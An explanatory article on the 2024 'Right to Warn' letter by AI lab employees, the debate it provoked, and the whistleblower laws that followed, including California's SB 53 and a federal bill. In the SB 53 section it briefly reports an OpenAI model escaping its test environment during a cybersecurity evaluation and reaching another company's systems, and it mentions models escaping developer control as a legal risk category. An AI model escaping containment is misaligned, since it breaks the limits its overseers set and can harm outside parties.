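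Saunders illustrated the last resort with the example of Eve, who works at a fictional company called AICorp. She reports a concern through the anonymous channel, and the company doesn't respond within the 30 days its policy allows. She then talks to a reporter, keeping the confidential details to a minimum. Saunders argued that the company should not punish her for this, but that she would have no claim to protection if she had ignored a working channel and posted a rant containing intellectual property.

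### Would it give safety staff carte blanche?

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, told the signatories they were making a serious error. He agreed that whistleblower protections must exist in some form, but thought disclosing a leading lab's confidential information could be "outright dangerous", however good the motive. He also thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will, based on their own judgement". In his view, the signatories should have asked only for freedom to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material.

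Achiam also thought the letter would damage trust. He wrote that lab leaders had long let their staff worry in public about AGI, as long as nobody shared confidential information. If safety researchers now claimed a right to publish it, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the researchers would lose a chance to object before a launch.

"Carte blanche" is a poor description of the principle as written, since the principle tells employees to use an adequate channel first. But if companies had adopted it in June 2024 without building such a channel, employees could have gone to the public at once, and the phrase would have been more accurate. Achiam was right to see a problem in the letter's failure to specify who decides whether a channel is adequate or has failed. Saunders thought companies should not retaliate against someone who goes public "claiming the process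 has failed", which seems to leave the decision to the employee.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered his point about trust from her own experience. She said colleagues had sought her out for launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay or stop a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. She added that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for staff who thought it was not complying with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments. But Askell was describing objections she made inside the company, and Achiam was at least as worried about what people might publish afterwards.

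Achiam's account of how freely staff could speak looks too generous. Mowshowitz observed that current OpenAI employees did not speak publicly as if confidentiality were the only limit. Leopold Aschenbrenner's story, which Mowshowitz also recounts, suggests that even going to the board could be risky. Aschenbrenner says he received an official warning for sharing a memo about poor security with OpenAI's directors after a major security incident. He says that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than just warned. The company's main official reason was a leak, involving a document he had sent to outside researchers. Achiam, by then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company's subpoenas to nonprofits in a post that TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* quotes. He introduced the criticism as "possibly a risk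 to my whole career", although the subpoenas were already public.

The signatories' main reply to Achiam was that employees should never need the last resort. Saunders wrote that they would not need it if the other processes were fair and responsive. According to Mowshowitz, Saunders and Ziegler argued that the aim was to get companies to create a procedure that people would use. Hilton stressed that the public has no good way to tell whether a company is keeping its voluntary commitments, so it depends on employees who can speak without fear. He gave OpenAI credit for dropping a clause that had threatened the vested equity of people fired for breaching confidentiality, but noted that the company could still fire people for such breaches and sue them for damages.

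The incentive they describe makes sense, but it works only on a company that has accepted the principle. Such a company has a reason to build a good private channel, because it would then have little to fear from public disclosure. A company that doesn't want outsiders hearing complaints has no obvious reason to promise leniency to people who go to the press.

Mowshowitz accepted the other three principles, calling them "entirely uncontroversial", but rejected the one on public disclosure as written. He thought Achiam had exaggerated, but he still expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage and thought no promise not to retaliate would be credible. He did think it was reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blackball people who sound the alarm. For anything more, he preferred a regulator who could receive confidential information. If that failed and the danger was extreme, he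 thought employees should break the rules and accept the consequences. In his view, Kokotajlo had set the example by taking a stand without revealing anything confidential.

Mowshowitz may have accepted more than he intended, because Saunders reads the principle of open criticism as already letting employees publish confidential information that isn't intellectual property. Accepting the consequences is also a lot to expect of people, and few of OpenAI's departing employees had followed Kokotajlo's example.

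Mowshowitz's doubt about promises is harder to answer. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. A company that had promised not to retaliate could give the same explanation, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was true.

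### Responses from companies and outside critics

The companies said little. A Google spokesman declined to comment to the Times, and DeepMind did not immediately reply to Axios (*OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Besides its hotline, OpenAI pointed to a new safety committee, but that was also internal, run by directors and the company's own safety leaders. Askell's posts, which she made in her own name, seem to be the closest Anthropic came to responding.

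Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, criticised the letter for nearly the opposite reason to Achiam's. In *The Open Letter*, he wrote that he had expected details about bias, misinformation and loss of control, and was baffled that former employees were worrying about "a piece of paper they signed". He thought that if they believed the public was in danger, they should say what they knew and accept the loss, and that they could always write books. This underestimates what they risked, since a company can sue over a breach of confidentiality as well as withhold money. He was also asking for the disclosures that the signatories wanted companies to stop punishing.

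Despite his objections in Platformer, Casey Newton concluded that current and former employees should be able to talk about the risks they see. Later that month, Kantrowitz (2024) agreed in *AI Employees Should Have a "Right To Warn" About Looming Trouble* that reasonable rules allowing such warnings made sense, given how powerful the technology was becoming.

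## What companies and lawmakers did about the letter's demands

By 1 July 2024, less than a month after the Right to Warn letter, whistleblowers had formally complained about OpenAI's contracts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter dated that day to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. They wanted the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from taking concerns to regulators.

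The complaint avoided the gap in whistleblower law that the letter's signatories had described. It alleged that OpenAI's contracts were themselves illegal, so nobody had to show that any of the company's safety decisions broke the law. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto called the contracts "restrictive and illegal" in its press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), and said they kept staff from raising concerns about AI safety with federal regulators. These were allegations, not findings by the SEC. Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, it would have helped only people who wanted to talk to the government, and the signatories had also asked for freedom to talk to the public.

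Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, obtained a copy of the whistleblowers' letter. His staff spoke to OpenAI's twice in July and requested records. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman, citing both the SEC complaint and the Right to Warn letter, and asked for answers by 15 August to three questions:

- whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms from its agreements, with copies of the new versions
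- how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them
- how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time

The question about employees' requests was the sharpest, since workers should not need their employer's permission to report to a regulator. But Grassley was the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled, so he could ask OpenAI for records more easily than he could compel the company to produce them.

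### Departures, and a plan with a critic

Meanwhile, safety researchers, the people best placed to use any new protections, were leaving OpenAI. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's count that about 16 out of 30 remained. It named several who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman and Todor Markov, who later contradicted Altman in Musk's lawsuit. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying teams had increasing influence over what was published. If he was right, OpenAI was restricting the usual way for researchers to warn outsiders without breaching confidentiality.

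OpenAI's spokesperson did not dispute the count and nearly repeated the company's June statement to the Times about its safety record and "rigorous debate." The count was Kokotajlo's own estimate, and he could not speak for everyone who had left. He acknowledged that some members of the disbanded superalignment team were doing similar work elsewhere in the company.

That month Kokotajlo and William Saunders also wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models that included whistleblower protections. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the two men told Wiener that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI had betrayed its 2022 plan for AI companies to test for dangers, commit voluntarily to responses, and offer the results as a template for regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the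 bill.

Although Dean Ball, a policy writer, had criticized SB 1047, he and Kokotajlo published joint proposals in TIME later in 2024. *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with both men, describes the proposals. Developers would have to disclose important new capabilities they observe while training a model and the goals or specification they train it to follow. They would also have to publish their safety cases and risk analyses. Their employees would get whistleblower protections similar to those in SB 1047.

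Ball thinks rules are very likely to make the problem they address worse in some important way. He also thinks that institutions adopt new technology more slowly than people expect, and that some of the risks are therefore overblown. He could accept these proposals because they would require companies to disclose information without restricting what they could build. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, liked the plan but doubted that companies would consistently comply in good faith, so he also wanted mandatory outside testing. His doubt is a good argument for the whistleblower part of the plan, because if a company writes its own risk analysis, its employees may be the only people who can tell that it left something out.

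In the same interview, Kokotajlo confirmed that he had kept his equity and said that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. Anthropic had supported the bill and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, had opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million. It gives their employees two grounds for going to the authorities.

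One ground is that the company has broken the law. A large developer must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken its framework can report this as a violation of law, a kind of report California already protected. This largely addresses Jacob Hilton's worry about OpenAI releasing a model before its safety teams have finished testing it. In 2024 that would have been a broken promise, but it is now illegal if the published framework requires the tests. Something like the India test would be harder to report, because an employee would need to show that a framework included the agreement Microsoft apparently broke.

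The other ground requires no violation but is much narrower. It protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

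These thresholds exclude many serious harms. LawAI notes that the wording seems to leave out a risk of 49 deaths, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to one person. Cyberattacks directed by a human are also excluded, however large. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Someone at OpenAI who foresaw this could have relied on the catastrophic-risk ground only if they were a covered employee and reasonably expected damage large enough to meet the thresholds.

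A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Neither ground explicitly protects talking to the press. The protections also don't cover contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety testing, or the staff of outside organisations that evaluate models.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and need only show that the report was a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if it loses. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliating, which LawAI considers far too little to deter a company this rich.

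Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, send anyone who makes a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report. This is better than a phone line to a single director, which Saunders gave as an example of a bad channel. But no independent expert sees the reports, and nothing makes the channel "verifiably anonymous", which the letter had asked for. LawAI thinks companies could probably work out who had complained, and nothing explicitly bars them from trying.

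In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI as publicly known to meet the definition of a large developer. Other companies may have met it without outsiders knowing, since companies often keep secret how much computing power went into a model.

*How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) linked these protections to concerns that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised. In its findings, the legislature credited a state working group on AI policy and called whistleblower protections one of the "key instruments to increase transparency", but did not mention the letter. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still counted the secure channel and the required notices about workers' rights as progress.

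### The federal bill

Grassley and five other U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. Its link to the Right to Warn letter is easier to document than in California's case, because Grassley had cited that letter to Altman nine months earlier. He also had other reasons. He told Altman he had been warning about restrictive confidentiality agreements for over a decade, and he had helped write the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate fraud law that followed Enron's collapse.

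The bill would protect reports of a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to "appropriately respond" when its AI seriously and specifically endangers national security or the public's health or safety. It would protect warnings about danger even if no other law had been broken, which LawAI called the bill's most important feature. It also sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify.

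However, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the words "appropriately respond" might require an employee to prove both that the danger existed and that the company dealt with it badly. An employer could then cite almost any response, even a superficial one, as a defence. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase, which has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law.

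On most other points the federal bill is more generous than SB 53. It covers former employees and independent contractors, and they could report to Congress as well as to regulators, law enforcement or their own managers. Someone who won a retaliation case could get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation. Companies could not enforce confidentiality agreements against people for making protected reports, but they could still ask people to sign them. The bill also does not explicitly include equity among the remedies, which is strange given that OpenAI used equity to get people to sign. Gitau and colleagues recommend changing both.

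California does better when a developer ignores its published safety framework, because doing so breaks state law. The only legal violations the federal bill covers are violations of federal law, so an employee reporting the breach would also have to show a danger or security lapse. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recommends covering reports that a company has failed to follow its own safety and security protocols.

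PolicySoup's page tracking the AI Whistleblower Protection Act still listed the bill in committee in July 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. In early December, Congress was still weighing what to put in the defence bill.

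### Has anyone used the protections?

It is too early to tell how many people have used SB 53. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year, starting in January 2027. The reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests, so employees could be using the law without any cases becoming known. The best-known insider accounts since 2024, from Markov and Rosie Campbell, came out in Musk's lawsuit.

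SB 53 might help in cases like the January 2026 dismissal of OpenAI's safety executive, who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Its burden of proof is designed for disputes over why a company fired someone. Because a court can make the company prove its explanation, the law also partly answers Zvi Mowshowitz's doubt about promises not to retaliate. But her concerns, as reported, don't fit the definition of a catastrophic risk, so for SB 53 to cover her, she would probably have needed to be reporting a violation of some law. The federal bill might have covered her if she reasonably believed that OpenAI was failing to respond to a substantial danger to the public.

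Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who goes to a journalist after official channels have failed. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect disclosures to journalists when reporting through those channels has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Their proposal is close to the letter's most disputed principle but adds an exception for emergencies.

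| The letter's demand | American law by December 2026 | Company policy |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against criticism about risk | Partly: SB 53 bars contracts that stop covered employees reporting to authorities | OpenAI dropped nondisparagement from its standard exit papers |
| An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts | Partly: SB 53 requires an internal channel whose reports reach directors | OpenAI and Anthropic had internal hotlines in 2024 |
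| Freedom to raise concerns publicly while protecting trade secrets | Not in SB 53 or the federal bill | No known pledge |
| No retaliation for disclosing confidential information publicly when other processes fail | Not in SB 53; proposed as an addition to the federal bill | No known pledge |

Congress could also undo some of what California has done. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill in June that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If the override covered SB 53's safety rules and Congress did not replace them with equivalent ones, an employee who reported that a company had ignored its own safety framework would be in the same position as Hilton's hypothetical employee in 2024.
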